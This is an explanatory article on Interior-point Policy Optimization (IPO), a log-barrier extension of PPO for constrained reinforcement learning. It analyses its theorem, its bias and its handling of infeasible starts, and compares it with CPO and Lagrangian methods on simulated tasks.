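# Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) for constrained reinforcement learning

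## What problem was IPO designed to solve?

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for tasks in which an agent should maximize reward while keeping an average cost, such as delay, energy use or collisions, under a set limit. Yongshuai Liu, Jiaxin Ding and Xin Liu (*IPO*, AAAI 2020) built it by adding a term to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method. Identity Preference Optimization, which trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, is a different method with the same abbreviation (*Explicit Preference Optimization*, 2025).

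Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent observes the state s of its environment, takes an action a, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Here the policy is a neural network π_θ, with adjustable weights θ, that turns a state into probabilities over actions. One run of the task is a trajectory, or episode, and the return of a policy is the sum of discounted rewards that it collects on average:

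J_R = E[ Σₖ γᵏ R(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁) ]

In this formula, k is the step number, R is the reward, E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary training adjusts θ only to raise J_R.

Many tasks have a second side. Liu and colleagues give the example of a cellular network whose operator wants to send as much data as possible, while users need the average latency (the delay on their data) and the rate of lost packets to stay within bounds. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models such a task by adding a cost signal C, separate from the reward, and a limit d on the expected cost J_C:

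maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

When there are several costs, each has its own limit. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. The formula gives no credit for reducing a cost further once it is under its limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the de facto standard in constrained reinforcement learning and defend separating reward from cost. They point out that a reward for assembling widgets is of little use to a robot with a different job, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the job is. They also concede the main objection, that somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly.

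### Limits on a step and limits on a total

Instantaneous constraints apply to every action. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a robot arm is rewarded for how well it places an object, and a constraint limits how far the arm may twist. A gentle movement later does not make up for twisting too far once. Cumulative constraints apply to a total or mean over the whole trajectory. A limit on average latency is cumulative, because a slow moment does little harm if the rest of the traffic is quick.

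IPO deals with cumulative constraints only, and the paper covers two forms. One limits the discounted sum of costs:

J_C = E[ Σₖ γᵏ C(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁) ] ≤ d

The other limits the mean cost per step over a trajectory of T steps:

J_C = E[ (1/T) Σₖ C(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁) ] ≤ d

A discounted limit gives little weight to what happens late in a long episode. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than one per cent of the same cost at the start. The mean counts every step equally, as a promise about average latency requires. The advantage of the discounted sum is that it can be computed recursively, since the expected cost from any state equals the expected cost of the next step plus γ times the expected cost from the state after it. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this recursion. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey by Liu, Halev and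 Liu that shares two authors with the IPO paper, reports that Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) supports only limits with this property. CPO is one of the two methods against which Liu and colleagues tested IPO.

Both forms are averages over trajectories, so a policy can meet the limit and still incur a high cost on some of them. In one of the IPO paper's test tasks, an agent collects apples in a field with eight bombs, and one version allows it to hit one bomb per play on average. Ignoring discounting, a policy that hits all eight bombs in one play out of eight, and none in the other seven, meets that limit exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the usual CMDP limit does not guarantee a cost below d on every trajectory, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same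 point about isolated unsafe actions. To find such cases, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes and counts a policy as tail-safe only if that figure is also within the budget.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) gives some evidence of how large the gap can be. It compares training a language model with a limit on expected harm and with a limit on the harm of each answer. Under the limit on expected harm, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps of training, because very safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. Only a few were unsafe under the limit on each answer.

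Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven formulations, including stricter ones that require the total cost of an episode, or the cost of every step, to stay under d with probability 1. They explain that the limit on expected total cost is so popular because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as return. When the two share a discount factor, a weighted combination of reward and cost is just another reward, so any standard algorithm can maximize it.

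### Why a fixed penalty does not set a limit

Because of that convenience, one shortcut is to replace the constraint with a penalty by choosing a sensible weight w and subtracting w times the cost from the reward. A small example shows how this goes wrong.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a busy route, which earns a return of 10 and causes 4 near-collisions per shift on average, or a quiet route, which earns 6 and causes none. The limit d is an average of 1 near-collision per shift. The best feasible policy takes the busy route a quarter of the time, for an expected cost of 1 and a return of 7. If a penalty of w per near-collision replaces the limit, the busy route scores 10 − 4w and the quiet one scores 6. The robot always takes the busy route when w is below 1, at a cost of 4, and always takes the quiet route when w is above 1, giving up return that the limit would have allowed. At w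 = 1, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so maximizing the score doesn't select the mixture with a cost of 1.

The problem gets worse if the task changes. If the reward for the busy route rises from 10 to 14, the switch happens at w = 2. A penalty of 1.5, which used to keep the cost at zero, now results in a cost of 4, even though the acceptable number of near-collisions hasn't changed.

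In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a similar result for a problem with a continuous range of choices. They minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while requiring sin x to stay below some level between 0 and 1. Every penalty weight below 1 drives sin x to its maximum, every weight above 1 drives it to zero, and no weight gives the solution to the original problem. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an equally simple example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and no fixed weighting of rewards ensures that it learns to do so.

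Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, it still has to be found. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search for the right penalty took seven full training runs. They object to penalties only where limiting the cost is a requirement, which seems right, because a penalty then solves a different problem. They accept that a penalty may be the better tool where the cost is a soft preference to be traded against performance.

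The classical remedy is to let the weight follow from the limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ is a price on cost, and it enters the combined objective like this:

J_R − λ (J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

In the delivery example, the right value of λ is 1. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 would let the robot take the busy route half the time and increase its return from 7 to 8, so one more unit of permitted cost adds one unit of return. With a limit of 4 or more, the constraint would have no effect and λ would be 0. λ therefore resembles w, but the designer chooses d, and that choice determines λ. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for trips and pays a fine for collisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer sets the fine, whereas in constrained reinforcement learning the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the fine rises until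 the car meets it. Primal-dual methods, IPO's other main competitors, make this adjustment during training.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A penalty that reaches the right level only late in training does not prevent earlier constraint violations, such as collisions. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) distinguish two goals that they think the field often conflates. Safe exploration requires the policy to respect the limits throughout training, while safe convergence requires this only of the final policy.

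Which goal matters depends on where training happens. In a simulator, a crash does no harm, so safe convergence is enough. A factory robot that learns on the job may move at random in its first hours, with people nearby. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend judging an algorithm by its average cost throughout training, as well as by the return and cost of its final policy. The methods discussed here probably can't be perfectly safe throughout training. They are model-free, meaning that the agent has no model of its environment and learns only from experience, and Liu, Halev and Liu consider some constraint violations inevitable for such an agent.

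The IPO paper covers both goals. It criticizes Lagrangian methods partly because they satisfy the constraints once the policy has converged but not consistently during training.

### The objective IPO takes from PPO

PPO is a policy gradient method. Such methods make an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and less likely if it turned out worse. The measure of "better" is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action itself. The gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is then:

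∇J_R = E[ ∇ log π_θ(aₖ | sₖ) Aₖ ]

Collecting trajectories is expensive, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on the same batch. But the batch describes the policy that produced it, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps often led to destructively large changes. Their solution tracks the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action, rₖ = π_θ(aₖ | sₖ) / π_old(aₖ | sₖ), and maximizes a clipped surrogate:

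L_CLIP = E[ min( rₖ Aₖ, clip(rₖ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₖ ) ]

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and an action had probability 0.10 under the old policy, the objective stops growing once the probability rises to 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 when it is negative. The minimum makes the objective pessimistic, because the loss from an update in the wrong direction, such as making an action with negative advantage more likely, counts in full however far the ratio has moved.

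Clipping made a large difference in the PPO paper's tests. Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very bad result on one task.

PPO needs only first derivatives, which keeps it cheap and simple, but its objective contains no cost at all. The clip keeps a new policy close to the old one, whether or not the old one was safe. Liu and colleagues take this objective and put the limit back, so that the problem IPO tries to solve at each update is:

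maximize L_CLIP subject to J_C ≤ d

IPO was designed to keep PPO's simplicity, work for both discounted and mean costs, accept several limits at once and be easy to tune. According to the IPO paper, neither existing approach met all these requirements, because CPO requires second derivatives and is hard to use with more than one constraint, while Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the learning rate and the starting value of the multiplier λ. IPO moves the limit into the objective as a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the limit d. The idea comes from interior-point methods in classical optimization. The paper reports no known earlier use of these methods in constrained reinforcement learning.

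## How does the barrier work, and what does the theorem guarantee?

An ideal penalty would equal 0 when a policy is feasible (J_C ≤ d) and minus infinity when it is not (J_C > d). Maximizing PPO's clipped surrogate plus this penalty is the same problem as maximizing the surrogate subject to the cost limit. But a gradient-based algorithm can't use this penalty because it is flat on both sides of the limit. It therefore has no gradient to discourage the cost from rising as it approaches d, or to bring it back down once it exceeds d.

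IPO replaces this penalty with a smooth curve, the logarithmic barrier:

log(d − J_C) / t

Here log is the natural logarithm, d − J_C is the slack, and t is a positive number that the designer chooses before training. A larger t delays the barrier's fall towards minus infinity until the cost is nearer the limit, which makes it a better copy of the ideal penalty. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with t = 20 and t = 50. Each of the m limits gets its own barrier, and the full objective is:

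L_IPO = L_CLIP + Σᵢ log(dᵢ − J_Cᵢ) / t

The barrier is slightly positive when the slack is above 1, and it keeps growing as the slack grows. IPO therefore slightly favors reducing a cost that is already within its limit, which the original constrained problem does not.

The algorithm is short. The designer sets PPO's clip range and t, and each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for N trajectories and record the observations, actions, rewards and costs.
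2. Compute the advantages and the current value of each J_C from these records.
3. Move the policy's weights along the gradient of L_IPO with a first-order optimizer such as Adam: θ ← θ + α ∇L_IPO, where α is the learning rate.

This is PPO with one extra term per limit, and there is no multiplier to update.

### How the slack sets the weight on cost

The derivative of log(d − J_C) is −∇J_C / (d − J_C), so the gradient of the whole objective is:

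∇L_IPO = ∇L_CLIP − Σᵢ ∇J_Cᵢ / ( t (dᵢ − J_Cᵢ) )

A Lagrangian method with multiplier λ subtracts λ∇J_C from the reward gradient. IPO does the same with λ = 1/(t × slack), so it acts like a Lagrangian method whose multiplier follows directly from the slack. For a limit of d = 25 and t = 20, the weight changes like this:

| Expected cost J_C | Slack | Barrier, log(slack)/20 | Weight on cost, 1/(20 × slack) |
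|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0.115 | 0.005 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 24.9 | 0.1 | −0.115 | 0.5 |
| 24.99 | 0.01 | −0.230 | 5 |

The barrier works through its slope, which is a thousand times steeper at the bottom of the table than at the top, even though its value hardly changes over this range. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, compare the effect to forces on a particle. The objective pulls the particle towards the boundary, the constraint pushes it back harder the closer it gets, and it comes to rest where the two forces balance.

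However, the agent has to estimate the slack from a limited number of trajectories, and dividing by a small slack magnifies any error in the estimate. If the true slack is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.01, the weight on cost is 5 when it should be 0.5. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) shows that the estimated gradient can take extreme values fairly often, and that it is biased even when the estimates of the cost and of its gradient are each right on average. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) calculates how many trajectories are enough for a given accuracy. This number grows with the fourth power of 1/slack, so halving the slack multiplies it by 16.

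The gradient also contains ∇J_C, and Liu and colleagues do not say how to compute it. The average cost of a batch is measured under the old policy, so it stays constant while the weights change during an update. Putting this average into the logarithm would add a term with no gradient, and the result would be ordinary PPO.

Later constrained versions of PPO usually fill this gap with cost advantages. A cost advantage A_C is an advantage computed from costs instead of rewards. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, both start from an estimate equivalent to this one:

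J_C(π_θ) ≈ J_C(π_old) + E[ rₖ A_Cₖ ] / (1 − γ)

The ratio rₖ is the same as in PPO. When an update begins, every ratio is 1 and the cost advantages average out to zero, so the estimate equals the measured cost. The estimate then rises if the policy makes costly actions more likely. Both methods also clip the ratio, but they take the maximum of the clipped and unclipped terms, where PPO takes the minimum, so that the estimate tends to overestimate the cost. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is for discounted costs, and a limit on the mean cost per step would need a different factor.

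### Bias and the choice of t

The smallest possible example shows what the barrier does to the solution. Suppose the task is to maximize x subject to x ≤ 1, so that the answer is 1. With a barrier, the objective becomes:

x + log(1 − x) / t

Its derivative is 1 − 1/(t(1 − x)), which is zero at x = 1 − 1/t. The optimum is therefore 0.95 at t = 20 and 0.98 at t = 50, and no finite t gives exactly 1.

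The delivery robot from the first section has the same structure. If it averages x near-collisions per shift, its return is 6 + x, and the limit is 1. With t = 20, the barrier leads to 0.95 near-collisions per shift and a return of 6.95, compared with a best possible return of 7. Unlike a fixed penalty, the barrier can select this mixture of routes because its weight on cost changes with the cost.

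The shortfall of 0.05 is the barrier's bias, and Milosevic and colleagues cite IPO as a practical example of it. The bias can look much larger in the cost than in the return. The policy settles where λ, the return gained per extra unit of cost, equals 1/(t × slack), so the remaining slack is 1/(tλ). If λ = 0.01 and t = 20, the policy leaves 5 units of the cost limit unused. Under a limit of 25, it would stop at a cost of about 20, although the lost return is still only 0.05.

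Raising t reduces the bias but makes the objective harder to maximize. In the example, the second derivative at the optimum is −t, so gradient ascent with a constant step size settles there only if the step size is below 2/t. This limit is 0.1 at t = 20 and 0.04 at t = 50. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in training, where a larger t gave higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence.

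Reward and cost both rose with t, so the IPO paper recommends choosing t by binary search. The search starts from a large value N and needs at most on the order of log N trials to find a t that gives a high reward within the limits. In practice, the search started from the largest discounted return in the task and took a few trials to find a suitable t, which stayed the same when the limit changed.

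In the toy problem, though, every t gives a feasible answer. If some values of t fail in practice, it is probably because noisy estimates and imperfect optimization push the policy over the limit when the barrier leaves too little slack. Each value tried presumably also requires a training run, so the search carries some of the burden that Ramirez and colleagues complained of with fixed penalties.

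IPO's three inventors later switched from a fixed t to one that rises gradually. They did this in *CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021), a method for dividing up the capacity of mobile networks that they developed with Zhi-Li Zhang. They call tuning a fixed t time-consuming and warn that a large t can cause large fluctuations near the limit.

The classical barrier method also takes this approach. It solves the problem for a small t, multiplies t by perhaps 10 or 20, and starts again from the last solution. The textbook chapter *Interior-point methods* says a single fixed t can work for small problems with a good starting point and moderate accuracy, but is otherwise "rarely, if ever, used". IPO uses the classical barrier without the schedule for increasing t.

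### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 in the IPO paper bounds the bias. With m limits, the L_CLIP of IPO's solution is at most m/t below the best that any feasible policy can reach. For one limit and t = 20, the bound is 0.05, which equals the shortfall in the toy problem. The proof assumes that L_IPO has a strictly feasible maximizer.

The argument is the standard one for barrier methods. Liu and colleagues reverse the signs and minimize, but it is easier to follow as a maximization:

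1. Let θ* be the maximizer of L_IPO, and let sᵢ be its slack under limit i. The gradient of L_IPO is zero there, so ∇L_CLIP(θ*) = Σᵢ ∇J_Cᵢ(θ*) / (t sᵢ).
2. Set λᵢ = 1/(t sᵢ). The equation in step 1 now means that the Lagrangian, L_CLIP(θ) − Σᵢ λᵢ (J_Cᵢ(θ) − dᵢ), also has zero gradient at θ*.
3. Conclude that θ* maximizes the Lagrangian. Its maximum is then L_CLIP(θ*) + Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢ. Each product λᵢ sᵢ equals 1/t, so the maximum is L_CLIP(θ*) + m/t.
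4. For a feasible policy, every term λᵢ (J_Cᵢ − dᵢ) is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as L_CLIP. No feasible policy can therefore have an L_CLIP above L_CLIP(θ*) + m/t.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are sound, but step 3 needs an assumption that neural policies do not meet. A point where the gradient is zero may not be the function's global maximum. Boyd and Vandenberghe rule out this possibility by assuming that the problem is convex, which in a maximization means a concave objective and convex costs. A neural policy's return and cost do not meet these conditions as functions of its weights.

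Suppose the objective has one hill of height 6 and another of height 10, both well inside the limit. Gradient ascent that starts on the lower hill ends near its top, where the gradient of L_IPO is zero. The policy there scores about 4 below the best one whatever t is, far more than the m/t bound of 0.05. Step 3 fails because the Lagrangian's maximum is on the other hill. For general non-convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues prove only that their barrier method reaches an approximately stationary point, where the objective's gradient and the weighted constraint gradients nearly cancel.

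The proof does work for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, if the problem is written in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Return and cost are linear in these frequencies, as are the equations that make them consistent with the environment, so the problem is a linear program and therefore convex. With barriers on the cost limits, any stationary point is a global optimum of the barrier problem, and m/t bounds the lost return itself.

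The delivery robot is one such case, and its only variable is the share of shifts on the busy route. In *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, Lee, Yang and Park (2026) analyse a related linear program for tasks without cost limits. They show that the barrier makes its objective strictly convex, and that the error shrinks in proportion to the barrier's weight. But Milosevic and colleagues note that the linear program does not apply once a neural network or another approximation represents the policy.

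Ni and Kamgarpour prove part of the result for policies with adjustable weights. They put the barrier on the true return and bound the gap to the best policy by m/t plus a term that depends on how well the policy class can represent good behaviour and another that depends on how far training is from a stationary point. The bound requires the policy to keep exploring, and common policy types fail this condition as they become nearly deterministic.

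Theorem 1 has a second limitation, which would remain even if everything were convex. Its guarantee concerns the clipped surrogate in a single update, where a gap that would be trivial in the return may be large. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rescale advantages to roughly a standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.2, clipping allows a gain of at most 0.2 times the average size of an advantage, so L_CLIP cannot rise above about 0.16 in one update. A gap of 0.05 is almost a third of that. PPO also takes only a limited number of gradient steps per batch, so it may stop well short of the maximizer that the theorem describes.

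The bound for one update therefore doesn't imply a bound on the final policy's return, or even show that an update improves the policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the CLARA paper that IPO added barriers to PPO "without theoretical guarantee for the policy improvement".

### When the policy crosses the limit

The theorem also doesn't cover the policies that training passes through. In the toy problem, suppose x = 0.9 and t = 20. The gradient is 1 − 1/(20 × 0.1) = 0.5, half what it would be without the barrier, but a step size of 0.3 still moves x to 1.05, past the limit. PPO's clip does not prevent this kind of overshoot, because it allows the same change in an action's probability however small the slack is.

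*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls log barriers suitable for safe exploration only if the steps are small enough not to jump past the barrier. Usmanova and colleagues ensure this by limiting the step size so that no step uses more than half of the remaining slack. If the initial policy is safe and some regularity conditions hold, every policy during training is then safe with high probability.

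Ni and Kamgarpour extend this guarantee to CMDPs and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had proved safe exploration for such a method before. To get within ε of the best return, their method needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a leading method that controls only the average violation. In their gridworld test, IPO also stayed safe throughout training, but only after they tuned its fixed step size by hand.

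Once the cost exceeds the limit, the slack is negative and its logarithm is undefined. The gradient formula still produces a number, but with the wrong sign. At x = 1.05 and t = 20, the weight on cost is 1/(20 × −0.05) = −1, so the update rewards higher cost and pushes x further past the limit. The textbook convention sets the barrier to minus infinity outside the limit, which avoids the reversal but provides no gradient to bring the cost back within the limit. Liu and colleagues give no recovery rule for this case.

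The same difficulty arises if the first policy is infeasible. Classical methods handle this with a preliminary stage, called phase I, that ignores the objective and searches for a strictly feasible point. CLARA has such a stage, but the published IPO procedure starts directly from an initial policy. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a feasible start as one of IPO's weaknesses.

The need for a feasible starting policy may have mattered in the IPO paper's own experiments. In Point-Gather, the task with apples and bombs, Liu and colleagues report that the randomly initialized policy had a cost of about 0.8 in the version with a limit of 1, where such a policy is feasible. The main version has a limit of 0.1. If its starting policies had a similar cost, training began with a slack of about −0.7, where the barrier is undefined. Liu and colleagues do not explain how those runs got under the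 limit.

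## How does IPO compare with CPO and Lagrangian methods?

IPO, CPO and Lagrangian methods all move a policy towards higher reward and lower cost, so each needs a weight on cost. IPO calculates the weight from the current slack, as 1/(t × slack). CPO solves for a new weight at every update, while Lagrangian methods adjust the previous one. Most of the differences between the methods follow from how they set this weight.

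### How CPO updates a policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. TRPO keeps each new policy inside a trust region, meaning close enough to the old policy for the old policy's data to remain a good guide. It measures closeness by the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and allows an average of at most δ. CPO adds the cost limit and solves this problem at each update:

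maximize g·Δθ

subject to (J_C − d) + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

Here Δθ is the change in the network's weights, g is the gradient of the reward objective, b is the gradient of the cost, and H contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence. Reward and cost are thus straight-line estimates, and only the trust region is curved. The solution has the form:

Δθ = β H⁻¹ (g − λb)

The calculation gives both the step length β and the weight λ on cost. Inverting H takes too much computation for a neural network, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate the products it needs. It then shortens the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy both constraints.

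The delivery robot averages x near-collisions per shift, earns 6 + x, and has a limit of 1 near-collision per shift. Suppose the trust region lets x change by at most 0.3 per update. From x = 0.5, CPO moves to 0.8 with a weight of 0, because this update can't reach the limit. Another full step would exceed the limit by ending at 1.1, so CPO stops at exactly 1, where the weight is 1.

If a bad estimate then takes the robot to 1.4, no policy in the trust region meets the limit. CPO switches to a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as far as the trust region allows, here to 1.1. The next ordinary update returns x to 1.

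Real costs are curved and noisy, so CPO can overshoot. Achiam and colleagues bound the overshoot in one update:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ M / (1 − γ)²

M is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With their experimental settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 5,600 × M. Point-Gather has only eight bombs, so the bound is uninformative there once M exceeds about 0.0014. The bound also assumes an exact solution of the trust-region problem, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

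The IPO paper overstates CPO's guarantee when it says that CPO is certain to satisfy the constraints once the policy is feasible. Achiam and colleagues claim only near-satisfaction, and they recommend a safety margin. In most of their tasks, they added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

### The IPO paper's objections to CPO

CPO as published needs second derivatives, which Liu and colleagues object to. The *Constrained Policy Optimization* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes CPO as "very complex in terms of implementation". But the second derivatives come from TRPO, and the cost limit does not depend on them. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) used a PPO version of CPO as a baseline.

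The IPO paper's claim that CPO cannot handle a limit on mean cost comes from a table in Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. The claim is correct for the 2017 CPO algorithm, whose derivation uses discounted costs throughout, but later work extends the approach to long-run average costs. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) derives a corresponding update, and *ACPO* (2023) presents a full algorithm.

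The objection about several constraints is partly right. Achiam and colleagues define the update for any number of constraints, and finding the weights for m constraints is a convex problem with only m + 1 variables. However, their closed-form solution, recovery step and experiments each handle only one constraint. If a policy violates two constraints at once, the designer has to decide how to reduce both costs. Milosevic and colleagues nevertheless call the extension to several constraints trivial.

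### Why Lagrangian methods lag and oscillate

A primal-dual method alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then it changes λ according to the measured cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

The learning rate η sets how fast λ adjusts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that turning PPO into a Lagrangian method takes little new code, because the only change is to replace the reward advantage A with A − λA_C.

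λ adjusts late because it depends on the sum of past violations. Suppose the delivery robot has just reached the limit, x = 1, with λ still at 0. Each iteration changes λ by 0.1 × (x − 1) and then x by 0.1 × (1 − λ). The correct λ is 1, but λ cannot rise until the robot has exceeded the limit. It takes about 16 iterations to reach 1, and by then x is about 2. The cost then starts to fall, but λ keeps rising as long as x is above 1. When x gets back to 1, λ is about 2, so x keeps falling, almost to 0. The cycle repeats indefinitely.

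Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this pattern as one known from control engineering. An integral controller responds only to the accumulated error, and a badly tuned one produces oscillations in which the control lags the error by a quarter of a cycle. Curvature in the reward and cost can damp these oscillations, but the robot's return and cost are linear, so the oscillations are undamped.

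Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,previous))

I is the running sum of J_C − d, kept at or above zero. The proportional term responds to the present violation, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost, even when the cost is still within the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method. In the robot example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 cuts the peak cost from about 2 to 1.55. The cost then dips to about 0.9 and settles at 1.

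Stooke and colleagues tested PID control on Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. On the four tasks they examined in detail, a proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of learning rates for λ. Raising the learning rate also removed the oscillations, but at high rates λ swung between extremes and the return fell.

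Later results for PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tuned PID control further and reported very strong results on Safety Gym. Oscillation remains a research problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to reduce it with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and describes the ordinary Lagrangian and PID updates as special cases of this method.

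Tessler and colleagues prove that Lagrangian methods converge to a feasible policy if λ changes much more slowly than the policy and every local minimum of the cost is feasible. But changing λ slowly also delays the response to a violation. Stooke and colleagues point out that the policy may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

### The three approaches side by side

| | IPO | CPO | Lagrangian methods |
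|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weight on cost | Current slack | A new calculation at each update | Past violations; PID adds the current violation and any rise in cost |
| Computation | First derivatives | Second derivatives and a line search | First derivatives |
| Infeasible start | Barrier undefined, no recovery rule | Recovery step that only reduces cost | λ rises until cost falls |
| Several limits | One barrier each | General update, but a recovery step for one limit only | One multiplier each |
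| Bias at the optimum | Unused slack of 1/(tλ) | None from the constraint | None from the constraint |
| Main guarantee | Surrogate within m/t of the best, if the problem is convex | Bounded violation per update, if solved exactly | Feasible policy at convergence, under assumptions |

IPO's bias and its quick response both arise because its weight depends only on the current slack. The robot can therefore keep a weight of 1 only by keeping a slack of 1/t. A Lagrangian method can stay exactly at the limit because λ keeps its value when the violation is zero, but this reliance on past values also makes λ slow to respond. IPO's weight rises before any violation, whereas an ordinary λ that starts at zero stays there until the policy breaks the limit.

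In principle, CPO avoids both IPO's bias and the lag of Lagrangian methods, but its update is more complicated to compute and depends on good local estimates. CPO and Lagrangian methods also have a way to bring an infeasible policy back within the constraint limit, which IPO as published lacks. This difference may matter more than the others to a designer who starts with a random policy, since that policy may be infeasible.

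### The experiments of 2019

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks, averaging ten runs with different random seeds:

| Task | Goal and constraint | Discounted limit | Mean limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | Collect two apples, avoid eight bombs | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Point-Circle | Run around a circle, stay in a narrower safe region | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Run on two legs, respect a speed limit | 50 | Not tested |
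| Mars-Rover | Cross a grid quickly, avoid holes | Not tested | 0.01 |

The baselines were CPO and PDO, a primal-dual method that used the same clipped surrogate as IPO. PPO and TRPO served as unconstrained references, and they had higher rewards and higher costs than the constrained methods.

With limits on discounted cost, IPO reached a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO on all three tasks. CPO converged faster but stopped improving once it met the limit, while IPO continued to improve. PDO, a Lagrangian method, eventually matched IPO on Point-Gather, although its performance varied more during training. It performed worst on Point-Circle. On HalfCheetah-Safe, it met the limit but earned the lowest reward.

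The experiments with mean limits compared only IPO and PDO. IPO met the limit with a high reward on all three tasks. PDO ended above the limit on Point-Gather and varied more on the other two.

Liu and colleagues tested IPO with two limits at once by adding mines to Point-Gather, with a separate limit on how many the agent could hit. IPO met both limits in all three combinations they tried, which ranged from three bombs and five mines to eight of each. This shows that adding a second barrier can work, but the test is easy because bombs and mines carry the same cost and call for the same behaviour. Reducing one cost does not obviously raise the other. The test also did not include CPO or PDO, so it does not show that IPO handles several constraints better than they do.

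The robustness test also covered only IPO. The agent's actions were numbers between −1 and 1, and random noise disturbed their outcomes at scales of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Liu and colleagues report that IPO still found a satisfactory policy at a noise scale of 0.5, but they don't claim that it did at 1.

The IPO paper also varied the settings of both methods on Point-Gather. PDO's results changed when the starting value of λ went from 0.01 to 0.1, and lowering its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 slowed convergence. IPO responded more predictably to changes in t. This supports the claim that t is easier to tune than PDO's two interacting settings, but one task is weak evidence for a general claim about tuning.

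### The test with a looser limit

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues raised the Point-Gather limit from 0.1 to 1 bomb per play. IPO earned almost the same reward as PPO, and CPO almost the same as TRPO, so the limit reduced neither method's reward by much. But CPO finished with about 1 bomb per play, more than a random policy's average of about 0.8, while IPO finished with about 0.25.

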